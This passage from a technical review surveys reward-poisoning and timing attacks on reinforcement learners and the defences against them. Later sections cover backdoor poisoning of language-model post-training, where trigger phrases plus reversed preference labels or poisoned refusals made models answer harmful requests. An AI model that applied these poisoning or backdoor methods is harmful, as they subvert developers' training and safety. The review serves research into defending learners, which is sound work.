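These results come from two games and one algorithm. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or tested the attack on other games, other kinds of learning algorithm or a physical robot. Short delays might affect PPO quite differently because it evaluates each action using rewards from many steps.

In their 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues describe the attack but do not test it. They call it Asynchronous Reward Injection, classify it as black-box and report that it produced the target action in 75% of target states. The text of the original paper contains neither the name nor the percentage, though the percentage may come from one of the paper's plots. The black-box label is misleading because the trained attacker reads the learner's entire Q-network.

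Research on reward attacks still focuses on changing reward values. *When Critics Disagree* (2026), for example, presents an attack on soft actor-critic, which uses two Q-networks to estimate the value of each action. When the two estimates disagree, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from some of the rewards. This timing makes the attack more efficient, but each altered reward still has a false value.

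The recent attack most similar to reward delay targets language models that are already trained. In *ChronosAttack*, Moafi and Vashagh (2026) studied agents that request information from several tools at once and read each result as it arrives. The attacker delays some results without altering any. In one task, the model Qwen3 had to choose among three tree-planting programmes. It never chose the programme favoured by a report on equity when it read that report first, but chose it in all 30 trials when it read the report last. The attack involves no rewards or training, so it is not evidence that reward delays work. Like the Atari study, this one simulated the delays, presenting the results in a chosen order instead of slowing down real tools.

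## How changing a reward's timing differs from changing its value

Sarkar and colleagues present reward delays as a separate kind of attack from changes to reward values. The attacker does need different access, but the update equation contains only a number. If the true reward at step t is r_t and the attacker delivers an older reward, r_j, the learner receives

r_j = r_t + (r_j − r_t)

which is the true reward plus a change of δ = r_j − r_t. A timing attack is therefore a value attack in which every delivered reward has to be a recent true one.

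### What the restriction implies

Sarkar and colleagues do not draw the following consequences, which are inferences from this equation and from the proofs about value attacks.

A timing attack passes any range check, because the environment produced every reward that arrives. The attack also cannot create reward, because the learner receives each true reward at most once. An attacker who wants one action to look better therefore has to take reward away from another. If the attacker drops nothing, the total delivered over training falls short of the true total only by the rewards the attacker still holds. When that is eight rewards, each between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most 8 even after a million steps, so comparing totals would not reveal the attack.

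The change δ also cannot exceed the spread of true rewards within the attacker's window. If that spread always stays below Δ₁, the safe threshold for tabular Q-learning, every timing attack fails under the earlier assumptions about exploration and step sizes.

Few tasks are likely to meet this condition. Suppose a lane-keeping reward changes by at most 0.01 per step and can arrive eight steps late, so δ can reach 0.08. With γ = 0.99, Δ₁ is 0.005 times the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best action, so the gap would have to exceed 16 in every state. A bad steering command that the car corrects within ten steps lowers the return by at most about 1.1, so the theorem gives no guarantee here, although short delays may still do little harm in practice. The theorem is more useful where rewards change slowly but every mistake has lasting consequences.

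The proof that attacks succeed above Δ₃ does not apply to timing attacks. It assumes that the attacker can deliver any reward the attack requires, but a timing attacker may need a reward that the environment has not recently produced.

### Two actions under delay

In the two-action example, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. Suppose the learner wrongly estimates a higher value for B and takes A only when it explores, on 5% of steps. With true rewards, it would soon correct this estimate.

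Now suppose every reward arrives one step late. The learner explores at random, so its current action doesn't depend on its previous one. Whichever action it takes, it receives a reward of 1 with a probability of 5%. Both actions therefore appear to have an average reward of 0.05, and the learner can't tell which is better.

An attacker who chooses which rewards to deliver can do more. When the learner takes A, the attacker withholds the 1 and delivers a stored 0. The next time the learner takes B, the attacker delivers the 1. A now appears to pay nothing. The 1s that A earned on 5% of steps are spread over the other 95%, so B appears to pay 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053, which is enough to sustain the learner's false preference for B.

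The attacker needs at least two stored rewards to choose from. With only one, the attack is no better than a fixed delay, because if the learner takes A twice in a row, the stored reward and the new one are both 1, and the attacker has to give one of them for A.

| Attack | Average reward delivered for A | Average reward delivered for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed one-step delay | 0.05 | 0.05 |
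| Swapping, one reward in reserve | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Swapping, two in reserve | 0.003 | 0.052 |
| Swapping, many in reserve | 0 | 0.053 |

Swapping can also reverse a correct preference. If the learner takes A on 95% of steps, the attacker has plenty of 1s to deliver when the learner takes B, and can deliver B's occasional 0s when it takes A. B then appears to have an average reward of 1 and A about 0.947, so B's lead is again 0.053.

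B's lead is small because the rewards the learner receives must have the same average as those it earned. If the learner took each action half the time, the attacker would have enough of both rewards to swap them completely. If it took A on only 0.5% of steps, B's lead would shrink to 0.005, which random fluctuations could easily hide. Exploration therefore gives a timing attacker more rewards to rearrange, although it makes value attacks harder by forcing the attacker to falsify more rewards.

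If a timestamp check forces rewards to arrive in order, the attacker can delay them all and skip a reward of 1 whenever it would land on A. That happens on about one step in 400, and each skip uses up one step of delay. An eight-step delay allows seven useful skips, enough for about 2,800 steps, after which the attacker must wait to rebuild the delay.

### The same best policy, but the wrong credit

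A steady delay does not change which policy is best. If every reward arrives k steps late, and nothing arrives during the first k steps, then

delayed return = γ^k · r₀ + γ^(k+1) · r₁ + γ^(k+2) · r₂ + … = γ^k × true return

Delaying every reward by k = 8 steps with γ = 0.99 multiplies every policy's return by 0.92, so the policies' ranking stays the same. A learner that compared whole policies by their returns would still find the best one. This holds only if the task never ends. In the row of five states, the reward of 1 comes on the last move, so even a one-step delay would push it past the end of the episode.

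Q-learning is vulnerable to changes in reward timing because each update credits the arriving reward to the action just taken. It can still recover if later states contain information about the action that earned the reward. In Breakout, a ball flying towards the bricks indicates that points are coming, so the learner can learn a high value for that state and pass it back to the action that hit the ball. The two-action example has only one state, so the state contains no information about earlier actions.

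Learners that add up many later rewards, such as PPO, should in principle be less affected by delayed rewards. With an eight-step delay, the sum for an action still includes the reward it earned, multiplied by 0.92. It also includes eight rewards from earlier actions, which add noise without favouring any particular choice.

The available evidence does not clearly support this prediction. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) added fixed reward delays to small artificial environments with eight states and eight actions. DQN, Rainbow (an improved version of DQN) and A3C all did worse as the delay grew. A3C's performance fell more than that of the other two, even though it sums rewards over several steps. This may be because it usually sums only a short run of rewards before relying on its own value estimate.

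Rajan and colleagues also delayed rewards in four Atari games, training for 10 million steps. Performance dropped most in Q\*bert. In Breakout it often did not drop at all, which they attribute to the long delays already in the game. This seems to conflict with Sarkar and colleagues' fixed-delay baseline, which kept a deep Q-learner's score close to 0 in Breakout. Differences in the learners, the training or the length of the delay might explain the conflict. Until someone tests these explanations, the claim that short, steady delays reliably ruin deep Q-learning is weaker than Sarkar and colleagues' results alone suggest.

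Delaying rewards can also cause a learner that uses a replay buffer to credit the wrong actions. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021) analyses a task that withholds all rewards until the end of an interval and then delivers their sum. The learner credits the last action with everything earned before it in the interval. If a single policy had collected all the data, this extra credit would be the same for every last action in a given state. But a replay buffer mixes data from older and newer policies, so the last action can be correlated with which policy earned the earlier rewards. If a car's newer policies steer better and also happen to brake more at the end, the learner will credit braking with the benefits of better steering.

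In the two-action example, this bias happens to help. Suppose every reward is delayed by one step, and half the buffer dates from when the learner preferred A and half from when it preferred B. The rewards recorded for A then average 0.905 and those for B average 0.095, because the learner earned more in the period when it mostly took A. The delay hides the difference between the actions only while the policy stays the same.

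Other kinds of delay can also leave the best policy unchanged but make it harder to learn. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) proved in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that delaying cooperating agents' observations and delaying the effects of their actions lead to identical optimal solutions. In their experiments, however, learning with standard methods was harder when actions were delayed, partly because the methods credited the wrong actions.

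One remedy for a steady delay is to give the learner a memory. Rajan and colleagues point out that its input must include enough past observations and actions to cover the delay. In the two-action example with a one-step delay, the learner would need to remember only its previous action. Taking A would then lead to a state with a reward of 1, and A's value would exceed B's by 0.9, which is the original gap of 1 multiplied by γ. The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with the delay, reaching about 1.7 million with six actions and an eight-step delay. Memory also helps much less against an attacker who keeps changing the delay.

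### Delayed rewards that identify their action

Rewards are often delayed even without an attacker. For example, a customer may buy a product days after seeing an advertisement. In theory, such delays are little cause for concern when the learner can tell which action earned each reward.

György and Joulani (2020), in *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied a learner that chooses among K actions for T rounds. An adversary fixes all the losses and delays in advance. If D is the sum of all the delays, the learner's regret is at most of order

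√(log K · (TK + D))

With two actions and a delay of eight rounds, TK is 2T and D is 8T. The delay raises the bound by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and the average regret still goes to zero. The learner can tolerate the delay because it stores each loss with the round and action it came from. Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explicitly assume in *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays* that each cost arrives with the timestamp of its action.

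Similar results hold when actions affect future states. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) gave the first regret bounds for learners whose feedback on one episode arrives several episodes later. The learner knows which episode the feedback belongs to and uses it to evaluate the policy it followed in that episode. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) later gave a bound that grows as slowly as possible with the numbers of states, actions and episodes and with the total delay.

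Kulkarni and colleagues introduce delays deliberately. Their learner keeps updating while it uses later episodes to evaluate an earlier policy, as if the feedback on that policy were late. This improved the best known bound for tasks with no delay. When late feedback can be reliably attributed to its source, a delay can do little enough harm to be worth adding.

### Delayed rewards without labels

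Learning is harder when rewards arrive without labels showing which actions produced them. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) studies a setting in which an adversary splits the loss from each action into parts that arrive over as many as d further rounds. The learner sees only the sum of the parts that arrive in each round. "Composite" refers to the splitting and "anonymous" to the missing labels.

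The best achievable regret in this unlabelled setting is of order √((d + 1)KT), compared with √((d + K)T) when each loss has a label. With a delay of eight rounds (d = 8), the unlabelled rate is about 1.3 times the labelled one for two actions (K = 2) and 2.9 times for 100 actions.

The learner can do without labels because it takes the same action for at least 2d + 1 rounds and learns only from the last d + 1, when every reward that arrives comes from that action. If d is 8, it repeats the action for at least 17 rounds and uses the last nine. The same method would defeat the swapping attack on A and B, because after enough repetitions of A, the attacker's window would contain only 1s and shuffling them would have no effect.

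That analysis assumes that the adversary fixes everything in advance, whereas a real attacker could react to the learner. Wan, Sun and Zhang (2022), in *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback*, describe a reactive adversary that reveals nothing. It secretly picks one of two actions as the good one:

- In odd rounds, the good action has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1. The adversary delays this loss by one round.
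- In even rounds, both actions have a loss of 1 if the learner has just taken the good action, and 0 if it has not. This loss arrives at once.

The learner receives a reward of 0 in every odd round and a total of 1 in every even round, as either 0 + 1 or 1 + 0. The rewards follow this pattern whatever the learner does, so it cannot find the good action.

This adversary controls both the losses and the delays, whereas a timing attacker controls only the delays. Wan and colleagues prove that when the losses are fixed in advance and only the delays react to the learner, regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, is unavoidable, and that a learner can achieve it by repeating actions in long batches. After a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, but the learner's average regret still goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

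Repetition works less well when actions change the state, because the learner cannot stay in one situation and try the same action 17 times. Mondal and Aggarwal (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward*, partly solve this for rewards labelled with the state but not the action. Their learner sticks to one action per state for a stretch of training, so any reward labelled with a state must come from the action chosen there, apart from limited spillover at either end of the stretch.

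The regret from the delay grows only with the square of the logarithm of training time, but the constants are large. With five states, two actions and a delay parameter of 8, the delay term in the bound exceeds 6 million after a million steps. The learner's total regret over that time could be at most about a million, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for training runs of this length.

The method fails if rewards have no label, because each total then mixes contributions from different states. Mondal and Aggarwal leave that case open, though it is the closest to the attack on Atari players.

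### Why order does not secure attribution

These theorems are compatible with the Pong results, where delays of a few steps stopped a deep Q-learner from learning. The theoretical learners either know which action earned a reward or act in a way that lets them work it out. The deep Q-learner does neither and pairs each action with whatever reward arrives.

The timestamp defence does not close this gap, because it checks only the order of rewards. A learner that matches rewards to actions does not need them in order, and György and Joulani's setting allows losses to arrive in any order.

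The learner could hold each record of state, action and next state until the matching reward arrives. This suits Q-learning, which already trains on old records from its buffer. It works less well for SARSA, a related method whose target uses the learner's actual next action, because that action may reflect an outdated policy by the time the reward arrives.

Matching does not protect against selective dropping. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 on 60% of steps and B on 40%, and both otherwise give 0. If an attacker drops 34% of A's rewards, all of them 1s, the remaining rewards for A average 0.26 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.39. A learner that ignored the missing rewards would learn to prefer B, although every reward it received was true and correctly matched. György and Joulani's learner can skip rounds whose feedback is badly delayed, but each skipped round can add up to 1 to its regret, so the theory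 offers no help against dropping on this scale, and the learner or its owner has to treat missing rewards as a warning.

The table compares value attacks with the two main forms of timing attack.

| | Value attack | Steady delay | Selective reordering or dropping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Control of the reward's source, or write access to the reward code, connection or stored data | Ability to slow the reward program, if the learner does not wait for it | Control over which reward arrives when; steering the learner also requires seeing its actions |
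| Limits | Depend on the attacker's access and the owner's checks | Rewards keep their values and order | Only recent true rewards, each delivered at most once |
| Detectability | A range check catches extreme values; finding others takes an independent record of rewards | Passes range and order checks; a log of action times reveals it | Passes range checks; timestamps reveal changes of order and gaps |
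| Remedy | Protect the reward's source and path; use learners that tolerate some false rewards | Match each reward to its action before updating | Match each reward to its action and investigate missing rewards |

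## Tests of defences against corrupted rewards

Range checks, timestamps and learners with corruption-robust regret each fail to stop some attacks. To stop more of them, a learner without an independent record of its rewards must make an assumption about how they were corrupted. Some defences assume random errors with stable statistics, and others assume an attacker who changes no more than necessary. Others train the learner against simulated attackers. Delay-tolerant learners assume that signals arrive late but with correct labels. Most tests have used corruption that fits the defence's own assumption, so high scores are weak evidence of how well it works against other attacks.

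### Correcting for random errors

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assumed that each true reward has a fixed probability of turning into each other reward. A *confusion matrix* lists these probabilities. If the only rewards are 1 and 0, there are two error rates: e₁, the probability that a true 1 arrives as 0, and e₀, the probability that a true 0 arrives as 1. The learner replaces each delivered reward with a corrected one:

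corrected value of a delivered 1 = (1 − e₀) / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

corrected value of a delivered 0 = −e₀ / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

If both error rates are 25%, the learner replaces a delivered reward of 1 with 1.5 and a delivered 0 with −0.5. A true 1 then yields 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1 on average, and a true 0 yields 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0. The corrected rewards are therefore right on average, although each one is wrong. With more than two reward values, the learner inverts the full confusion matrix.

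Q-learning with corrected rewards provably converges to the true Q-values, but the corrected rewards are noisier, so learning needs more data. The bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e₁ − e₀)², where e₁ and e₀ are the error rates. This factor is 4 when both rates are 25% and 25 when both are 40%.

When the error rates are unknown, a learner can estimate them by majority vote. For each state and action, it treats the most common delivered reward as the true one and counts the rest as errors. This works only if the same action in the same state always earns the same true reward. The table shows average scores from the 2018 tests, in which PPO learned five Atari games with 30% noise.

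| Game | No correction | Known error rates | Estimated error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alien | 538 | 1,669 | 1,543 |
| Carnival | 920 | 4,220 | 4,094 |
| Phoenix | 2,600 | 4,171 | 2,589 |
| MsPacman | 1,110 | 1,470 | 1,591 |
| Seaquest | 409 | 728 | 262 |

Wang and colleagues report an 80.8% improvement with estimated noise rates. They calculated this from the summed scores of all five games, so Carnival accounts for most of it. With estimated rates, the score did not improve in Phoenix and fell in Seaquest.

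The method also assumes that the error rates are the same for every state and action, which an attacker can easily violate. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 on 60% of steps and action B on 40%, and the learner tries both equally often. The attacker turns half of A's 1s into 0s and leaves B alone, so A's average falls to 0.3 and B looks better by 0.1. Overall, 30% of the 1s have become 0s, so a learner given only this overall rate corrects each delivered 1 to 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A's average rises to 0.43 and B's to 0.57, which widens B's false lead to 0.14. With two reward values and error rates that add up to less than 1, the correction scales and shifts every average in the same way, so it cannot change which action has the higher average reward.

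Estimating the rates would not help against the earlier attack that delivers −0.1 whenever the learner chooses A. Every reward for A is the same, so the majority vote returns −0.1 as the true reward and detects no errors.

### Predicting the reward with a network

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, replace the vote with a neural network, which can combine evidence from similar states. They divide the range of rewards into intervals. Given a state, an action and the next state, the network predicts how likely the delivered reward is to fall in each interval. The learner moves the delivered reward into the most likely interval. For example, if the intervals are 2 wide, a reward of 7.3 falls in the interval from 6 to 8. If the most likely interval is 2 to 4, the learner subtracts 4 and trains on 3.3.

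The general version, GDRC, also estimates the range of rewards and the number of intervals. It trains several networks with different numbers of intervals to find the point beyond which more intervals no longer increase the prediction error.

In the 2024 tests, PPO learned to control four simulated robots while random noise moved between 10% and 70% of rewards into other intervals. GDRC scored within 5% of the best result in 44 of 48 settings, while the best earlier method did so in about a dozen. GDRC can work even at 70% noise because the true interval may still be the most common one. If the false rewards were spread evenly over five other intervals, each would receive 14% of the total and the true interval would keep 30%.

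The results were more mixed for noise that did not follow this pattern. When random values between −1 and 1 replaced some rewards, GDRC scored 2,332 on HalfCheetah, below the 2,779 that PPO reached without a defence. On Walker2d, GDRC scored 2,275 and PPO scored 1,955.

Neither research team tested an attacker who chooses which rewards to falsify. To defeat the network, such an attacker needs to make false rewards the most common ones for an action, which may take very few changes if the learner seldom chooses that action. The network would then predict the false reward, and the learner would change any true rewards for that action to match. However, GDRC ignores the most extreme 1% of recent rewards at each end when it estimates the range, which might reduce the effect of a few enormous penalties.

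### Planning for the smallest sufficient attack

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) designed a defence against an attacker who knows the environment. The attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the sum of squares, that puts the target policy ahead of every alternative by a chosen margin. The learner receives the full table of poisoned rewards and knows the transition probabilities.

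If an attacker makes only the smallest change needed, a defender can infer something about the true rewards. In the example where A gives 1 and B gives 0, an attacker who wants B to lead by 0.1 would lower A to 0.45 and raise B to 0.55. A defender who knows this margin can work out that the true rewards are 0.45 + x for A and 0.55 − x for B, where x is zero or more. Because x could be huge, choosing B more often than A risks an unlimited loss. Choosing each half the time earns 0.5 whatever x is, and choosing A more often would earn less if x were 0. The defended learner therefore chooses each with equal probability and earns 0.5, compared with 0 for the target policy and 1 for the best policy.

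With more states, the defender solves a similar problem by linear programming. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much true reward as it appears to earn under the poisoned rewards, so the defender can calculate a guaranteed minimum without seeing the true rewards. In some environments, however, there are possible true rewards under which this policy earns less than the attacker's.

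The tests used small environments, the smallest of which was a chain of four states. There, the attacker's target policy scored −0.42, the defence 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. This comparison makes sense only if −0.42 is the score under the true rewards, although the figure's caption attributes it to the poisoned rewards. The defence also outscored the target policy in a 9-state navigation task and an 18-state grid, as long as it assumed a margin at least as large as the attacker's. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence, because it hid which alternatives scored below the target policy by exactly the attacker's margin.

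If the attacker's margin is larger than the defender assumed, the defence fails completely and returns the target policy. Suppose the defender in the two-action example allows for margins up to 0.2. An attacker can defeat the defence by aiming for 0.21, which requires changing each reward by 0.605 instead of 0.55, an increase of only 10%. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that a strategic attacker would take the defender's choice into account, but leave that problem to future work.

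Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, model defence against reward poisoning as a T-round game between the defender and an adaptive attacker. Their defence, Exp3-DARP, keeps adjusting its parameter with Exp3, a standard algorithm for choosing among options when an adversary controls the payoffs. Its regret relative to the best fixed parameter is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't guarantee good performance if every setting of the defence does badly against a particular attacker.

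### Robust policy gradients

Some learners may resist corruption without a special defence. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) reports that *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) found that natural policy gradient, a relative of PPO, withstands corruption of a fixed share of its data if the false rewards are bounded. Averaging helps explain why. If 10% of the rewards in a batch are false and each is off by at most 1, the batch average is off by at most 0.1.

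This reasoning applies to the average over a whole batch, but an attacker may concentrate the false rewards on one action, so reversing the signs of rewards is a weak test of robustness. In the Hopper experiments described earlier, reversing 1% of rewards harmed TD3 far less than action evasion on the same share of steps. Part of the difference is due to the size of the changes. Reversing a typical good reward of 4 changes it by 8, whereas the action-evasion penalty was 25.

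### Training against attackers

Sasnauskas and colleagues trained a learner on simulated attacks, starting from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a network that trains on many tasks and then learns a new one without changing its weights. DPT reads a record of its recent actions and rewards and predicts the best next action, so an attacker can mislead it after training by falsifying rewards in that record.

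AT-DPT runs 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to lower the true reward, with a penalty for exceeding a budget, while the network learns to predict the best action from the corrupted record. An oracle supplies the correct actions.

The main tests used bandits with five actions, whose average rewards lay between 0 and 1. The attacker could falsify 40% of rewards. A fixed attacker added the same amount to the reward each time the learner chose a given action. An adaptive attacker was itself a transformer and could respond to everything the learner had done so far. Both kinds of attacker had trained against AT-DPT. The table gives the regret over 500 steps, where lower is better. Thompson sampling is a standard bandit algorithm, and crUCB is an existing algorithm designed to tolerate corruption.

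| Learner | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Random fixed amounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 90.2 | 34.1 |
| crUCB | 88.4 | 85.1 | 32.0 |
| DPT | 61.6 | 97.9 | 37.3 |
| AT-DPT, trained on fixed attacks | 22.8 | 88.1 | 39.7 |
| AT-DPT, trained on adaptive attacks | 38.0 | 37.1 | 41.4 |

Training DPT on fixed attacks cut its regret under such attacks by almost two-thirds. Against the adaptive attacker, the same network did about as badly as learners with no defence. This is probably because a fixed attack is easy to recognise. The rewards for each action form two groups, one true and one shifted by a constant, and the network can learn to rely on the larger group. An attacker who varies the false rewards may not leave this pattern.

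The same problem affects any defence tested only on existing attacks. Those attacks suit undefended learners, and a real attacker can study the defence and then choose a new attack. A defence is only as good as its result against the worst attack the limits allow, and a test with one fixed attack can overestimate that result but not underestimate it. The margin of 0.21 in the two-action example and the smudge that defeated state sanitisation both illustrate this.

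Training on adaptive attacks reduced regret to about 37 against both kinds of attacker. This is the strongest experimental result among these defences, but the attackers had trained alongside another copy of AT-DPT while it was still learning. An attacker trained against the finished network might do more damage. The attackers also aimed only to lower reward, not to teach a target policy.

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested AT-DPT on a 5 × 5 grid with two goals, where the attacker could change a reward by at most 1. Against attackers trained to target it, AT-DPT earned 242 per episode. Natural policy gradient, which has no defence against corrupted rewards, was almost as robust against the same attackers, earning 237, but it needed 100 episodes of practice in each new grid, while AT-DPT adapts within one episode.

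AT-DPT's need for an oracle is a serious practical limit, because few developers can already compute the best action in many similar tasks. When the second-best action replaced the correct answer on 30% of training steps, regret under a fixed attack rose from 24 to 41.

### Tolerating delay

Two deep-learning studies examine delayed signals, but neither included an adversary. In *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) delayed observations and actions, not rewards. On four simulated robots, a fixed delay of four steps cut SAC's score to 5% of its normal level, and a delay of eight steps cut it to zero.

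Their remedy has two parts. The first realigns the learner's records after it has acted, so that the network that estimates values trains on the actual state at each step. This raised the score with an eight-step delay to 47% of normal. The second gives the policy the list of actions taken since the last state it saw, because it cannot wait for late observations. With both parts, the score reached 85%, or 84% when the length of the delay varied.

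The realignment is similar to matching each reward to its action, and both depend on an accurate record of when each signal originated. An attacker who can falsify that record could make the learner misalign its data.

*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* does delay rewards, giving the learner only the total for each interval. The learner avoids the misplaced credit described earlier by splitting its estimate into one part for the earlier steps in the interval and another for the current step. Only the second part guides the policy, so good steering earlier in the interval no longer makes a car's final braking look good. In simulated robot tasks with a reward every 20 steps, this learner performed nearly as well as SAC with immediate rewards. It also handled intervals of 60 steps.

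This method suggests a defence against timing attacks, though the paper does not propose one. A learner could add up its rewards over each 20-step interval and train on the totals. Reordering rewards within an interval would then have no effect. An attacker able to delay rewards by eight steps could still push rewards from the last eight steps of an interval into the next, and dropping rewards would still lower the totals. Longer intervals would reduce the effect of delays but make learning harder.

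### The cost when rewards are clean

A defence runs all the time, including when nobody is attacking. The table compares learners with and without a defence on clean, undelayed signals.

| Defence | Task and measure | Without defence | With defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDRC | Hopper, score | 2,123 | 2,754 |
| GDRC | HalfCheetah, score | 2,621 | 2,698 |
| GDRC | Walker2d, score | 2,222 | 2,129 |
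| AT-DPT, trained on fixed attacks | Bandit, regret (lower is better) | 12.1 | 13.8 |
| AT-DPT, trained on adaptive attacks | Bandit, regret (lower is better) | 12.1 | 21.3 |
| AT-DPT, trained on fixed attacks | Grid, reward per episode | 307 | 267 |
| Realigned records and past actions | Simulated robots, % of SAC's normal score | 100 | 101 |

GDRC did little harm to performance on clean rewards, and its large gain on Hopper may be a quirk of that task, where PPO also scored higher with some kinds of noise than without any. Adaptive training did much more harm, raising regret on clean rewards by about three-quarters on average, although the increase varied considerably between runs.

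The confusion-matrix correction should do no harm on clean rewards if the learner correctly estimates that there are no errors, because the correction then leaves every reward unchanged. If the learner wrongly detects errors, the correction adds noise with no benefit. The method that divides rewards into intervals and learns from interval totals should also do little harm when rewards are immediate, because one-step intervals would leave no earlier steps to separate out.

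How much reward the worst-case defence gives up depends on the margin it assumes. Suppose A truly gives 1 and B gives 0. A defender who allows for any margin suspects that an attacker has promoted A, so the defender chooses at random and earns 0.5 instead of 1. A defender who allows for margins only up to 0.2 trusts the rewards, because the gap is 1, and loses nothing. But that defender has no protection against an attacker who uses a margin of 0.21.

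## Evidence from human feedback, language models and applied systems

Most of the learners described so far played games or controlled simulated robots. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, using rewards from people's judgements or from programs that check answers. Outsiders often supply the data behind these rewards, so an attacker may be able to manipulate them without breaking into any system.

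### How reward reaches a language model

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further in stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. They then train it on human preferences, for which people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt.

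One way to use these choices is to fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, so that

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

PPO then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The score is the delivered reward. Suppose people chose answer A over answer B in 90 of 100 comparisons. The fitted scores differ by ln(90/10), or about 2.2. If an attacker reverses 10 of the choices for A, the gap falls to 1.4, and it takes 41 reversals to put B ahead. An attacker who reverses choices only on prompts that contain a rare trigger phrase needs far fewer reversals, because those prompts have few honest comparisons to outweigh.

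Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to favour the chosen answers. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace preferences with a program that compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs tests on its code, and awards 1 or 0. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 6 of 12 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1.

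| Source of reward | What an outsider might supply | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | Comparisons | The model gives bad answers high scores |
| DPO | Comparisons | The language model learns the false preference directly |
| User votes | Prompts and votes | Training favours answers that the attacker provoked and approved |
| Answer-checking program | Problems, reference answers and, in shared training, whole answers | The program works correctly but rewards something harmful |

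These are mostly cases of data poisoning, in which the victim runs its own training on tampered data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a compromised model. According to the review, many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows which training procedure the victim will use.

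### Reversing preference labels

RankPoison, published in 2024, was an early attack on human feedback. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it made a model's answers much longer when a trigger appeared. Another attack from that period corrupted the feedback so that a single trigger word led the model to comply with harmful requests.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, asked how many labels an attacker must reverse to make DPO learn a chosen policy. They studied a simplified case in which every answer has a fixed list of features and the policy depends on a weighted sum of them. In this case, reversing one label shifts the gradient (the direction in which training pushes the weights) by an amount that doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. The attacker has to find a set of labels whose shifts add up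 to the total the target policy requires.

Each shift has a length of at most 2β, where β is one of DPO's settings. If the required total has length G, the attacker must reverse at least G/(2β) labels, which is 15 when β = 0.1 and G = 3. Even an unlimited number of reversals may not be enough, because the shifts may not combine in the right direction. The paper also gives conditions that rule out every attack with a given number of reversals. They hold when the individual shifts are weak and point in different directions. As in the three-action bandit, shared features can protect a learner.

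Yang and colleagues tested their two algorithms on the Stanford Human Preferences data set, reversing 7 of 50 comparison labels in one test and 10 of 401 in another. Both algorithms found the right labels in the smaller test. In the larger one, only the faster algorithm was practical, and it did better when the comparisons were unlike each other. They had created each target by reversing randomly chosen labels and computing the result, so they knew it was reachable. The tests therefore show that an attacker can work out which labels to reverse, but they don't show that an attacker could reach a policy worth having. In a full neural network, the effect of reversing a label also changes during training, which makes the calculation much harder.

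### Poisoning two stages at once

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether attacks on different stages of training reinforce each other, using Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the fine-tuning data, the attacker added an ordinary-sounding trigger phrase to some of the 4,500 examples of refusals and replaced those refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data, the attacker added the same phrase to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

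Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough to make the fine-tuned models comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the phrase. Training on clean preferences then reduced that rate to nearly zero. The table gives the results for the smallest model when the attacker could also poison the DPO stage.

| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs reversed | Harmful requests answered when the trigger was present |
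| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

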